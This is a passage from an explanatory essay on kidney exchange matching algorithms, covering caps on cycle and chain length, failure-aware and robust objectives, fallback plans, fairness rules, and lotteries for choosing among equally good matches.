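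The theorem and the data are compatible because the real pool was small and most of its patients were highly sensitized. In the made-up pool, if each donor suits only 2% of patients instead of 20%, the chance that some third pair can complete a three-way cycle drops from 98% to about 4%. With 10,000 pairs, the chance would return to 98%, even if the patient still had only one suitable donor. A chain doesn't have to return to where it started, so it can reach such a patient without that third pair. Ashlagi and Roth wrote in 2021 that no exchange was yet large enough for the idealized result to hold.

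The best evidence that a limit on chain length can be harmless comes from Chang and colleagues, who tested a limit of ten steps on 25 pools, each with 200 pairs and ten unpaired donors. They computed a lottery over the matches with the most transplants that made the lowest chance of a transplant as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Without the limit, the lottery used chains of more than ten steps in every pool, so the limit did restrict the lottery. Imposing it shortened the average chain from 4.2 steps to 3.6, but the distribution of patients' chances was "practically indistinguishable" from before.

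This result is reassuring about a limit of ten, but programmes that cap chains usually set the limit at three or four. The pools also had ten unpaired donors each, so the software could replace one long chain with several shorter ones, which isn't possible with a single unpaired donor. The comparison was between distributions, so it doesn't show how each patient's chance changed. If one patient's chance fell from 60% to 30% while another's rose from 30% to 60%, the distribution would look the same, but the choice of limit wouldn't be neutral as defined earlier, because it changed both patients' chances.

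### How countries set their caps

*Modelling and optimisation in European Kidney Exchange Programmes* (Biró, van de Klundert and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the rules across Europe and found large differences.

| Country | Largest cycle allowed in 2019 | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | No chains from unpaired living donors, whose donations are illegal |
| United Kingdom | 3 | Prefers three-way cycles with a swap inside them |
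| Spain | 3 | Tests a second plan if part of the first fails |
| Netherlands | 4 | Reruns the match until every crossmatch is clear |
| Belgium and Portugal | More than 4 | Had not yet carried out a longer cycle |
| Czech Republic | More than 4 | Had completed a seven-way exchange |

According to Ashlagi and Roth, exchanges that serve several hospitals usually cap chain length at three or four, but Israel, the Czech Republic and two large American exchanges set no limit.

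The British cap is meant to reduce the risk that a medical or logistical problem will stop a planned exchange. The UK programme relied on several laboratories and considered only one plan in each run, so a positive crossmatch could block a whole cycle, with no new plan until the next run three months later. The programme prefers three-way cycles that contain a swap, so two of the pairs can still trade if the third drops out. The Netherlands sends its tests to one central laboratory and looks for another plan as soon as one fails, which makes a failure in a four-way cycle less disruptive. Dutch hospitals also share the operations in longer cycles.

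A higher British cap might well have produced more transplants. Barkel and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of real UK data by Manlove and O'Malley, which found that allowing four-way cycles could increase the number of transplants, but the programme still had a cap of three in 2019.

### Medical constraint or judgment about risk?

Some reasons for a cap are factual. A three-way cycle needs six operations at once, which a hospital with four free operating rooms can't do, although three hospitals with two rooms each can. How often crossmatches fail and how often donors back out are also factual questions, though the second is hard to measure. Barkel and colleagues describe two research groups that simulated chains in which the last donor waits to start another chain later. One group found that waiting donors reduced the total number of transplants because some of them withdrew, while the other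 found that they increased it. Both groups suspected that their results differed because their set-ups did.

Better data would narrow the range of sensible caps but wouldn't determine which one to choose. The Czech Republic and Poland don't require the operations in a cycle to be simultaneous, so simultaneity is not a medical necessity. Suppose a country could arrange 20 more transplants a year by giving up simultaneity, but once every few years somebody would donate a kidney and their patient would get none in return. One committee might accept this for the sake of the 20 patients. Another might refuse because the betrayed pair would be worse off than if they had never joined, while patients who go unmatched are no worse off than before. The two committees could agree on every number and still choose different caps. An objective that only counts transplants can't resolve their disagreement,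 because it treats a kidney given for nothing as just one more missed transplant.

A cap is therefore usually both a response to facts and a judgment about acceptable risk. This is compatible with the separation claim, because a cap is a limit the system must respect and so belongs in the specification. Biró and colleagues found that European countries set most limits of this kind in law or formal policy, where people can at least see them. But the solver's capacity can also influence a cap. In 2012 the US national exchange capped chains at 20 and planned to remove the cap if the software could handle the larger problem. The software's capacity helped determine which patients the specification allowed it to reach.

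A cap can also make up for something missing from the objective. Dickerson and colleagues simulated an exchange over 24 months and found that a chain cap of four led to more transplants than a cap of five, even though a higher cap only gives the software more options. The software chose the chains with the most planned transplants, but longer chains were more likely to fail, and unpaired donors sometimes left the exchange after a failure. A cap of four excluded some of the chains that were likely to fail, but it also excluded any five-step chain that was likely to succeed. If the objective weighted each planned exchange by its chance of going ahead, the software could distinguish between these chains.

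## Estimated failure probabilities

In the early UNOS kidney exchange, about 93% of the transplants that the software planned between October 2010 and November 2012 never reached surgery. *Failure-Aware Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2019) reports that a positive crossmatch stopped 16% of all planned transplants. Another 28% failed for other reasons, such as the patient getting a kidney elsewhere, somebody falling ill, or an unpaired donor running out of patience. A further 49% failed only because a different transplant in the same cycle or chain did.

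Failure is less common in some programmes. Barkel and colleagues report that about 69% of the transplants selected in the UK between 2019 and 2023 went ahead. Failure rates also depend partly on how hospitals behave. In *Reasons for Match Offer Refusals and Efforts to Reduce Them*, Leishman, Stewart and colleagues suggest that American hospitals could have avoided some refusals by stating more carefully in advance which donors they would accept. They add that the UNOS programme was considering "failure-aware matching", which accounts for the chance of failure when choosing a match.

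### The expected value of a cycle and a chain

A *failure probability* is the estimated chance that a planned transplant will not take place. Let $p_e$ be the failure probability of arrow $e$ and $w_e$ its weight. Because one failure cancels a whole cycle, the cycle's chance of success is the product of the chances for its transplants, assuming that failures are independent. The expected value of a cycle $c$ is therefore

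$$u(c) = \Big(\sum_{e \in c} w_e\Big) \prod_{e \in c} (1-p_e).$$

A chain can go ahead in part. Its third transplant happens if the first three all succeed, whatever happens to the fourth. Each transplant therefore contributes its own weight times the chance that the chain gets that far. Bidkhori, Dickerson and colleagues (2020), in *Kidney Exchange with Inhomogeneous Edge Existence Uncertainty*, write the expected value of a chain with $k$ steps as

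$$u(\text{chain}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \prod_{j=1}^{i} (1-p_j).$$

If every weight is 1 and every failure probability is 0.2, a chain of three transplants has an expected value of $0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.952$. A three-way cycle, which also plans three transplants, has an expected value of $3 \times 0.512 = 1.536$. Failure-aware software replaces the summed weights $w_c$ in the integer program with these expected values and keeps the same constraints.

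With equal weights and one failure probability $p$ for every arrow, a swap is worth $2(1-p)^2$ and a three-way cycle $3(1-p)^3$. The two are equal when $1-p = 2/3$, so the three-way cycle is better when $p$ is below 1/3 and the swap is better when it is above. For the swap and the loop in the four-pair pool, this gives:

| Failure probability | Value of swap | Value of loop | Software picks | Patient 1's chance | Chance for patients 3 and 4 |
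|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.280 | 1.536 | Loop | 0 | 51% each |
| 0.32 | 0.925 | 0.943 | Loop | 0 | 31% each |
| 0.34 | 0.871 | 0.862 | Swap | 44% | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.720 | 0.648 | Swap | 36% | 0 |

The middle rows show that a small error in an estimated probability can change who gets a kidney while barely changing the expected number of transplants. If the true probability is 0.32 and somebody estimates it at 0.34, the exchange loses about 0.02 of an expected transplant. But patient 1 goes from no chance of a kidney to a substantial one, and patients 3 and 4 lose any chance they had.

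### Tests on the UNOS records

Dickerson and colleagues ran failure-aware matching on 161 UNOS match runs from October 2010 to November 2014, with the exchange's cap of three pairs per cycle. They had to estimate the failure probabilities from incomplete records. They could be sure of the crossmatch result for only 23% of planned transplants. The 7% that reached surgery had negative crossmatches, and another 16% failed because the crossmatch was positive. Since 7 out of 23 is about 30%, they put the failure probability at 70%.

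They call this estimate optimistic because it leaves out every other reason for failure. Using the full 44% that caused a failure and the 7% that succeeded would give a failure probability of about 86%. Both figures are well above 1/3, so either would make the software prefer a swap to a three-way cycle.

The researchers tried two ways of assigning failure probabilities. One gave every arrow a 70% probability. The other gave a quarter of the arrows a probability between 0 and 20% and the rest a probability between 80% and 100%, so the average was still 70%. This split imitates how patients tend to be either very easy or very hard to match.

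| Failure probabilities | Expected transplants per run, ordinary matching | Expected transplants per run, failure-aware matching |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for every arrow | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Some very low, most very high | 0.51 | 1.89 |

When the probabilities are equal, the software can gain only by choosing better shapes, such as a swap instead of a three-way cycle or two short chains instead of one long one. When they differ, it can also choose the reliable arrows, which accounts for most of the extra transplants. The second row assumes that the exchange knows which arrows are reliable, so it is best read as what good estimates could achieve.

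A small example adapted from the paper's main proof shows how the choice of shape affects individual patients. One unpaired donor can start a chain through patients A, B, C, D and E. A second unpaired donor can give to either C or F, but a chain that reaches F ends there. The match with the most planned transplants uses the full first chain and gives the second donor's kidney to F, for a total of six. The alternative stops the first chain at B and has the second donor start a new one at C, which leaves out F and plans five transplants. If each transplant has a 30% chance of success, the six-transplant plan yields 0.73 expected transplants and the five-transplant plan yields 0.81. Patient C's chance rises from under 3% to 30%, while F's falls from 30% to zero.

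Dickerson and colleagues proved that in large random pools of highly sensitized patients with enough unpaired donors, structures like this are almost certain to be common. Any match that maximizes planned transplants then falls short of the best expected result, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the pool's size.

They tested wrong estimates by having the software assume one failure rate for all arrows while the simulation used another. When the true rate was 70%, any estimate from 40% to 90% did equally well, and an estimate of 10% reduced transplants by 0.13 per run. When the true rate was 20%, an estimate of 40% reduced transplants by 0.31 and did worse than ignoring failures altogether. The large losses occurred when the estimate and the true rate were on opposite sides of 1/3.

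This explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. Dickerson and colleagues describe their gains as robust to uncertainty about failure rates, while *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (McElfresh, Bidkhori and Dickerson, 2019) cites the same tests as evidence that the approach is very sensitive to those rates. The gains do seem robust for the early UNOS exchange, at least for the total, because its failure rate was so far above the threshold. This is less certain for the UK. About 31% of selected transplants there did not go ahead, and some of those presumably failed only because another transplant in the same exchange did. The failure rate for a single arrow is therefore probably below 1/3, and a pessimistic estimate could make the software give up three-way cycles that are worth attempting.

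### When sensitized patients' transplants fail more often

In the tests so far, a patient's sensitization had no effect on the chance of failure. If transplants for highly sensitized patients fail more often, software that maximizes expected transplants will tend to avoid those patients.

UNOS data showed no correlation between a patient's CPRA and the chance of failure, but data from another American exchange, the Alliance for Paired Donation, did. Patients there with a CPRA above 75 had a 50% chance of failing the crossmatch, compared with 5% for patients below 25. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that two effects may have cancelled out in the UNOS data. Highly sensitized patients are more likely to fail for medical reasons, but easy-to-match patients are more likely to drop out because they find a kidney elsewhere. UNOS matched less often than some competitors, which could take its easy-to-match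 patients while they waited for surgery. If the exchanges merged, the researchers expect that highly sensitized patients would probably have the higher failure rate overall.

So a failure probability can reflect competition between exchanges and a hospital's habits, as well as a patient's immune system. If a hospital often refuses offers it could have ruled out in advance, software that learns from its record could give its patients lower priority because of refusals they didn't make.

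The researchers simulated 24 rounds of arrivals and departures in pools modelled on UNOS, using the Alliance's failure rates, to see the effect of a correlation over time. They compared failure-aware matching with ordinary matching that maximized planned transplants. They also tried giving highly sensitized patients extra weight, using the same factor of $1+\beta$ as FutureMatch. The ranges below cover six pool sizes, from 300 to 800 total arrivals.

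| Extra weight $\beta$ | Change in all transplants | Change for highly sensitized patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to +7.1% | −40.0% to −15.4% |
| 1 | +1.0% to +8.1% | −26.1% to 0% |
| 2 | −1.3% to +4.1% | +1.2% to +18.8% |
| 3 | −2.1% to +4.3% | +5.6% to +35.1% |

Without extra weight, highly sensitized patients received fewer transplants at every pool size, although the percentages come from small numbers (the 40% fall was four transplants). With $\beta = 2$, both their total and the overall total rose in four of the six pool sizes. In the remaining two, highly sensitized patients still gained transplants, while the overall total stayed the same in one and fell by 1.3% in the other.

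In the pool of 700, failure-aware matching raised the overall total by 7.1% without the extra weight, but by only 1.8% with $\beta = 2$. For highly sensitized patients, the weight turned a 23.4% loss into an 11.2% gain. As with FutureMatch, better matching created a surplus, and a committee still has to decide how to share it.

### Probabilities as priorities

Dickerson and colleagues acknowledge that some people may think it unethical to let very different failure probabilities into the optimization, since the probabilities "act as a prioritization tool". Suppose pair 1 can swap with either of two other pairs. One has a patient with a CPRA of 10 and the other a patient with a CPRA of 80, so the Alliance's crossmatch failure rates are 5% and 50%. Pair 1's own patient has a 5% chance of failure in either swap. The two swaps are worth

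$$2 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 = 1.805 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.50 = 0.95.$$

The software picks the first swap. This has the same effect as a decision to put less sensitized patients first, although nobody made that decision. To make the two swaps equal, a committee would have to count the highly sensitized patient's transplant as 2.8 transplants, because $(1 + 2.8) \times 0.95 \times 0.50 = 1.805$.

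As one remedy, the researchers suggest setting all the probabilities equal. The two swaps then score the same, and the software can still account for the lengths of cycles and chains. In their tests with equal probabilities, failure-aware matching usually gave highly sensitized patients more transplants than ordinary matching did.

The exception was a small loss when the common failure rate was roughly 35% to 45%, and setting $\beta = 1$ was enough to remove it. Once the rate passes 1/3, the software starts to replace three-way cycles with two-way swaps, and highly sensitized patients often depend on three-way cycles. At still higher rates, the gains from failure-aware matching outweighed this effect. Assuming the same failure rate for all patients therefore does not equalize their chances of a transplant, and somebody still has to choose the rate.

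Using equal probabilities also discards information that could produce more transplants. One could instead use the best available estimates and put any priority for highly sensitized patients into the objective, where the public can see it. This fits the separation claim better because the value judgment has its own symbol, separate from the forecast. It also avoids giving the software numbers that everyone knows are false.

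But the committee can't choose $\beta$ without knowing how predicted failure rates vary with sensitization. In these simulations, highly sensitized patients needed a $\beta$ of about 2 to avoid losing out under the Alliance's failure rates, but no extra weight when failures were unrelated to sensitization. If the failure rates change, a $\beta$ that used to offset a disadvantage can give these patients an advantage. The committee would have to either state the outcome it wants for them and let engineers adjust $\beta$, or revisit $\beta$ itself whenever the estimates change.

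Exchanges can also end up with equal probabilities for computational reasons unrelated to fairness. Unequal probabilities make the program much harder to solve, because the value of a transplant in a chain depends on everything before it. Given an hour per pool, Dickerson and colleagues' solver handled 115 of 128 simulated pools of 700 pairs but none with 1,000. Bidkhori and colleagues note that most earlier methods either assumed equal probabilities or could not handle large exchanges. Their formulation allows different probabilities without listing every possible chain. A patient in an exchange that used one rate for everybody could not tell whether a committee had chosen it on principle or an engineer had chosen it to make the program solvable.

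### Attitudes to risk

Even with perfect estimates, it isn't obvious that an exchange should maximize the *expected* number of transplants. Bidkhori and colleagues illustrate this with a pool of three pairs and one unpaired donor, where three objectives select different matches from the same graph and probabilities. Maximizing planned weight selects a swap between pairs 1 and 2, which has an 84% chance of failing. Maximizing expected weight selects a swap between pairs 1 and 3, which has about a 10% chance of failing. Maximizing the worst-case outcome selects a chain that starts with the unpaired donor, whose kidney is certain to suit patient 1.

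McElfresh and colleagues developed the worst-case approach because failure probabilities are hard to estimate. Their method needs only a *failure budget*, written $\Gamma$, which is the largest number of transplants that might fail. It then selects the match that does best if those failures happen where they do the most damage. In their example, an exchange chooses between a chain of five transplants and two separate swaps. With $\Gamma = 0$, the chain is better, with five transplants to the swaps' four. With $\Gamma = 1$, the swaps are better, because in the worst case the chain's first transplant fails and none of the five take place, while one swap still provides two transplants. With $\Gamma = 2$, both plans can fail completely, so the method ranks them equally.

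The worst-case method is more cautious than maximizing the expected number of transplants. If each transplant has an 80% chance of success, the chain yields about 2.69 expected transplants and the two swaps 2.56, so choosing the swaps slightly lowers the expected number in exchange for protection against a single failure. However, in tests on real and simulated UNOS pools with one to five failures, the method raised the average score by about 1% and made results 1–2% less variable.

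McElfresh and colleagues suggest estimating $\Gamma$ from past exchanges. Data from those exchanges can show how often three transplants fail, but choosing $\Gamma$ also means deciding whether to plan for the usual number of failures or for an unusually bad week, which is not a purely factual matter.

Bidkhori and colleagues propose a compromise using *conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance that averages the results over the worst share $\alpha$ of possible outcomes. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the expected value, and lowering $\alpha$ puts more emphasis on bad outcomes. Their objective combines this measure with the expected value, but using the measure alone can change the choice in the four-pair pool.

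Suppose every failure probability is 0.2. The loop has a 51.2% chance of producing three transplants and otherwise produces none. The swap has a 64% chance of producing two. The loop has the higher expected value, but over the worst half of outcomes it averages only 0.07 transplants, compared with 0.56 for the swap. The loop is better when $\alpha$ is above about 0.74, and the swap is better just below that threshold.

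A good argument for staying with expected value is that an exchange runs its software many times a year, so good and bad runs largely average out, and a cautious rule may give up transplants for little benefit. The argument for caution is that this averaging doesn't help individual patients. A patient who prepares for surgery and then loses the transplant may be worse off than one who was never selected, and an objective that counts only completed transplants ignores that harm. Better data would make the failure probabilities more accurate but would not determine what $\alpha$ should be.

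McElfresh and colleagues apply the same mathematics to uncertainty about the weights, which includes both medical uncertainty and disagreement between policymakers, for example about whether young patients or the sickest patients should come first. Each arrow gets a maximum discount that reflects how uncertain its weight is, and the software favours matches that still score well when some of the discounts apply. A transplant that everyone values moderately can then be chosen over one that half the committee values very highly and the other half doesn't. This may be a reasonable way to settle a moral dispute, but it puts patients at a disadvantage because people disagree about their priority, and the software represents it as an allowance for error.

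### Fallback plans and fairness

An exchange can also prepare for failure by having a second plan ready, which researchers call *recourse*. Zhang, Dai and Li (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation*, distinguish three policies:

- With no recourse, a cycle goes ahead in full or not at all.
- With internal recourse, the exchange can rescue a smaller cycle from among the same pairs, as the UK does when a three-way cycle contains a swap.
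- With subset recourse, the exchange selects a slightly larger group of connected pairs and carries out the best plan that survives testing.

Subset recourse changes the earlier result for the four-pair pool. Suppose the failure probability is 0.4 and laboratories can test all five arrows before anyone has surgery. Without recourse, the software picks the swap, worth 0.72 transplants. With recourse, it can select all four pairs, carry out the loop if its three arrows pass, and otherwise try the swap. This is worth

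$$3(0.6)^3 + \big(1 - 0.6^3\big) \times 2(0.6)^2 \approx 1.21.$$

Trying the swap first and the loop second is worth only 1.13. The loop now comes first whatever the failure probability, because the exchange loses nothing by trying it, so the threshold of 1/3 no longer applies. Patient 1's chance falls from 36% to 28%, while patients 3 and 4 go from no chance to 22% each. The change in laboratory procedure altered the order of priority even though the objective stayed the same.

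Zhang and colleagues examined whether an exchange can combine fallback plans with a fairness rule. Their rule requires groups, such as white and non-white patients, to have similar average chances of selection within each level of sensitization. They note that equalizing the overall rates for men and women instead could put highly sensitized men at a disadvantage, because pregnancy can make women highly sensitized.

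In simulated pools of 100 pairs without recourse, a strict version of the rule reduced the total benefit by about 6.3% compared with maximizing the total, and a looser version reduced it by 0.7%. This percentage loss is called the *price of fairness*. The researchers then added subset recourse and gave each pair and each arrow a random failure probability between 0 and 30%. Selection rates followed a similar pattern to those without failures.

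That is encouraging, but the simulation drew the failure probabilities independently of race and sensitization. It therefore left out the case in which Dickerson and colleagues found the greatest harm, when the hardest-to-match patients also have the highest failure rates. Another limitation is that the rule equalizes the chance of being selected, not the chance of getting a kidney. If two groups each have a 40% chance of selection, but 80% of one group's planned transplants go ahead and only 50% of the other's, 32% of the first group and 20% of the second will get a kidney.

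## Choosing among equally good matches

Freedman and colleagues describe a pool of three pairs. The first has a type A patient and a type B donor, and the other two each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both, so one type B patient gets a kidney and the other waits. Each swap produces two transplants, so an objective that only counts transplants scores them equally. They note that the choice then depends on details of the solver.

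A *tie* occurs when several matches score equally well under the objective function. Ties are common when the goal is a count, because a count can take few values. A pool of 50 pairs has at most 51 possible totals, from zero to 50, shared by a huge number of possible matches. Weights that vary from patient to patient make ties rarer, but matches can still tie when patients have the same priority points.

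### How many optimal matches a pool has

Carvalho and Lodi (2019), in *Game theoretical analysis of Kidney Exchange Programs*, counted the matches that gave kidneys to the most patients in simulated pools based on Canadian data, allowing only swaps. In one pool of 50 pairs, at most 20 patients could receive kidneys, and 303,240 different matches reached that number. That pool was based on the Canadian programme in 2009, when about 14% of patients had a CPRA of 97 or more. By 2013 the share was 53%, which leaves fewer possible swaps. In a set of ten 50-pair pools based on 2013, each pool had between 1 and 6,736 matches that reached its maximum.

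When two matches treat the same patients through different swaps and cycles, patients have less reason to care which one the exchange picks. In *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs*, Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues (2021) therefore also counted the different sets of patients the best matches would treat. They allowed cycles of up to three pairs and averaged over simulated pools of each size.

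| Pairs in the pool | Best matches (Canadian data) | Different sets of patients (Canadian data) | Best matches (US data) | Different sets of patients (US data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 12 | 256 | 31 |
| 40 | 180,155 | 92 | 220,181 | 2,522 |
| 70 | 616,120 | 2,750 | 788,673 | 10,953 |

The true averages for large pools are probably higher, because the search did not finish within 30 minutes for about half of them. Adding the secondary criteria that some programmes use, such as preferring three-way cycles that contain a swap, still left thousands of best matches in the larger pools.

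### A school that never admits the twins

Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023), in *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences*, show what commercial solvers do with a tie. A school has three places left and five applicants. Two of them are twins who will only come together. Let $x_1$ be a switch that equals 1 if the school admits the twins, and let $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ be switches for the other three. The school wants to fill as many places as it can:

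$$\max\ 2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 \le 3.$$

Four solutions fill all three places. The school can admit the twins and one of the other three applicants, which gives three solutions, or it can admit those three applicants without the twins. The researchers gave the problem to Gurobi and CPLEX, two widely used commercial solvers, with their default settings. Both solvers always returned the solution without the twins, even when the variables were reordered. A school that relied on either solver would never admit the twins, although nothing in its goal counts against them.

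A lottery can treat all five applicants alike and still fill every place. The school admits the three single applicants together with a probability of 40%, and chooses each of the three solutions with the twins with a probability of 20%. The twins then get in with a probability of $3 \times 20\% = 60\%$, and each single applicant with a probability of $40\% + 20\% = 60\%$.

Kidney exchange software shows the same behaviour. Farnadi and colleagues compared several lotteries with the common practice of using the first optimal match the solver returns. Under that practice, the least likely patient's chance of being matched fell towards zero as pools grew. Changing the solver's random seed, which is supposed to vary its search, did not change the match it returned. Chang and colleagues found that a lottery could give a one-in-five chance to pairs that the solver alone almost never picked, with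 the same number of transplants.

### Deliberate priority

An exchange could instead break ties in favour of patients whom people think should come first. Freedman and colleagues designed their weights to do this, basing them on a survey of participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

They first asked 100 people to name four attributes that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not. Age drew 80 responses in favour, health-related behaviour such as diet or drug use 53, and general health 44. The next attribute, whether the patient had dependents, drew only 18, so the researchers kept the top three. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

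The researchers then reduced each attribute to two options, which gave eight patient profiles. A second group of 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs of profiles and chose who should get a kidney in each. To turn these choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile $i$ a score $p_i$ such that

$$\text{probability that a person chooses } i \text{ over } j = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

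The table shows the estimated scores, along with a second set of weights that the researchers used as a check.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Estimated score | Evenly spaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No major problems | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30 | Frequent | No major problems | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70 | Rare | No major problems | 0.070 | 0.997 |
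| 30 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70 | Frequent | No major problems | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The participants had never compared different numbers of patients, so the researchers did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants. Their software first finds the largest number of patients it can match. It then runs the optimization again with that number as a minimum and picks the match with the highest total score.

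In simulations of five years of daily matching, the software matched about 61.7% of pairs with or without the scores. Every profile had roughly that chance without the scores, but with them the software matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one. Almost all of the change affected pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor, which are hard to match. For these pairs, the scores were one of the main factors in who got a kidney, even though they were only used to break ties.

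The evenly spaced weights led to nearly the same results as the original estimated scores, although the gap between the top two profiles shrank from 0.764 to 0.001. A likely reason is that many ties are a choice between one patient and another, as in the three-pair pool, so only the order of the two weights matters. The exact weights can matter when tied matches differ by more than one patient. Suppose one match treats a patient from the top row and one from the bottom row, and another treats two patients from the second row. The first match has the higher total under the estimated scores (1.003 to 0.472), but the second has the higher total under the evenly spaced weights (1.998 to 1.993). Such cases evidently had little effect on the overall results.

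This helps a committee, which may find it easier to agree on an order than on numerical weights. Freedman and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange. Their participants may not represent the public and had no expert advice on questions such as the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. A real policy would also need to cover more than two ages, and two patients with the same profile would still tie.

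### What makes a lottery fair

A lottery avoids ranking patients, but the exchange has to decide how likely each match should be. Demeulemeester and colleagues compare several rules:

- The uniform rule gives every tied match the same probability.
- Maximin makes the lowest chance of any patient as high as possible.
- Leximin, which Chang and colleagues used in their test of the ten-step chain limit, starts with maximin and then does the same for the second-lowest chance, the third-lowest, and so on.
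- The Nash rule maximizes the product of all the patients' chances, so doubling one patient's chance makes up for halving another's.
- Random serial order puts the patients in a random order. The first patient rules out every tied match that leaves them out, the second does the same with the matches that remain, and so on. A patient who appears in none of the remaining matches is skipped.

Maximin ranks options only by the lowest chance any patient gets. If one patient can't have more than a 20% chance, maximin ranks giving two others 50% each the same as giving them 20% and 80%. Leximin ranks the even split higher.

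The four-pair pool from earlier sections shows how the rules can disagree. Suppose a committee counts patient 1's transplant as two, perhaps because that patient once donated an organ. The swap between pairs 1 and 2 then scores three, the same as the loop through pairs 2, 3 and 4. Patient 2 gets a kidney either way. The chances of the others, and of the school applicants, are as follows, with each twin counted as a separate applicant:

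| Rule | Each twin | Each single applicant | Patient 1 | Patients 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Maximin or leximin | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Nash | 60% | 60% | 33% | 67% |
| Random serial order | 70% | 53% | 33% | 67% |

The uniform rule favours the twins because they appear in three of the four solutions. It is easy to explain, but it makes a patient's chance depend on how many tied matches include them. Someone who appears in one of a thousand tied matches has a 0.1% chance of being selected. The result also depends on what counts as a separate match. If the same set of patients can be matched through a hundred arrangements of cycles, that set is counted a hundred times when the rule counts arrangements, but only once when it counts sets of patients.

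Leximin gives patient 1 the same chance as patients 3 and 4, since nobody's chance can rise above 50% without someone else's falling below it. Nash gives patients 3 and 4 twice patient 1's chance. Demeulemeester and colleagues describe a principle that supports the Nash result, *unanimous fair share*. If $k$ of the $n$ people whose fate depends on the lottery are always selected together, each of them should have a chance of at least $k/n$. For patients 3 and 4 this is two thirds. The Nash rule and random serial order always satisfy the principle, but leximin doesn't.

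People who think each person has an equal claim, however many others are on the same side, will prefer leximin, while those who think numbers should count will prefer Nash. The committee already counted numbers when it scored the two matches and decided that patient 1's past donation made up for the difference, so using the Nash rule would count them again.

Data entry can also affect the result. If the school enters the twins as a single applicant, their chance falls from 60% to 37.5% under the Nash rule and from 70% to 50% under random serial order. Leximin still gives everyone a 60% chance.

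*Fairness in Graph-Theoretical Optimization Problems* (Hojny, Spieksma and Wessel, 2023) compares maximin with a rule that requires exactly equal chances, as in the school's lottery, and shows that the highest equal chance can be zero. This happens in the four-pair pool. Patient 2 belongs to both cycles, so patient 2's chance equals everyone else's only if the exchange never carries out either cycle.

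### When the rules agree

The committee doesn't have to choose between leximin and Nash if the exchange allows only swaps and uses only matches with the most transplants. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver proved in 2005 that the leximin lottery is then also *Lorenz dominant*, which means that for any number $k$, the $k$ lowest patient chances add up to at least as much as the $k$ lowest under any other lottery over those matches. A Lorenz dominant lottery also maximizes the Nash product and scores best on the usual measures of equality.

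Chang and colleagues extended this result to swaps with weights, provided that every match in the lottery treats the same number of patients. Farnadi and colleagues note that a Lorenz-dominant lottery may not exist once longer cycles are allowed. A committee that raises the cycle cap from two to three may therefore have to choose between ideas of fairness, which it didn't have to do before.

A fair lottery can be found without listing every tied match. Chang and colleagues proved that any procedure for finding one best match can also produce a nearly optimal lottery if it is run a manageable number of times. In practice, the software uses column generation, as in the original matching problem, and adds tied matches that help the worst-off patients until no other match would improve the lottery. For a pool of 200 pairs and ten unpaired donors, computing the leximin lottery took about ten seconds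 on a laptop.

Random serial order is faster still when the weights are whole numbers. The software adds a bonus of 1/2 to the first patient in the random order, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third, and so on. The bonuses add up to less than 1, so they can never outweigh a transplant. Each bonus is larger than all the later ones combined, so an earlier patient always takes priority over later ones. In Demeulemeester and colleagues' simulated kidney exchanges, the worst-off patient's chance under this rule was at least 40% of the highest minimum chance achievable.

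An even simpler method is to shuffle the order in which the software reads the patients. Chang and colleagues found that shuffling produced a distribution of chances fairly close to leximin's. Demeulemeester and colleagues found that in almost all pools of 70 pairs, it left the worst-off patient with less than 5% of the best achievable minimum chance. These findings are compatible because the overall distribution can be close to leximin's even if one patient's chance is far lower. Shuffling probably helps most of the patients whom the solver would otherwise pass over, but an exchange that prioritizes the very worst-off needs a proper lottery.

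### Is the solver's own pick harmless?

An exchange that accepts the solver's pick loses no transplants in that run, and the committee gets the highest total, as it asked. Some patients had to miss out, but nobody chose them by age or race. Patients also could not have predicted the result, so to them the pick may seem as good as a lottery.

But a pick that patients can't predict may still be far from random. The twins would lose every year, just as they would under a rule against admitting twins. A patient whom the solver passes over stays in the pool, where the same software may pass over them again. In the 25-month simulation by Chang and colleagues, with swaps only, the solver's own picks, shuffling and leximin all matched about the same number of patients. But matched patients waited slightly less on average with shuffling or leximin, about 3.5 months compared with 3.7 with the solver's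 picks.

The choice among tied matches can also affect whether hospitals or regions cooperate. Carvalho and Lodi modelled Canadian provinces that each want kidneys for their own patients and can arrange some swaps internally. In one simulated pool of 40 pairs, only 1% of the best matches they sampled were stable, meaning that no province could help more of its own patients by changing its internal swaps. In other pools, all the sampled matches were stable. A solver that picks any match with the highest total could therefore give a province a reason to hold pairs back, which would affect later totals.

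The defence also wrongly assumes that a committee that asks for the most transplants, without saying who should get them, has decided that it doesn't matter who does. If its members learned that one patient could have a 60% chance instead of none, without any loss of transplants, they would probably want to discuss it. The solver's pick leaves the score unchanged but changes patients' chances, so it isn't neutral in the sense defined earlier.

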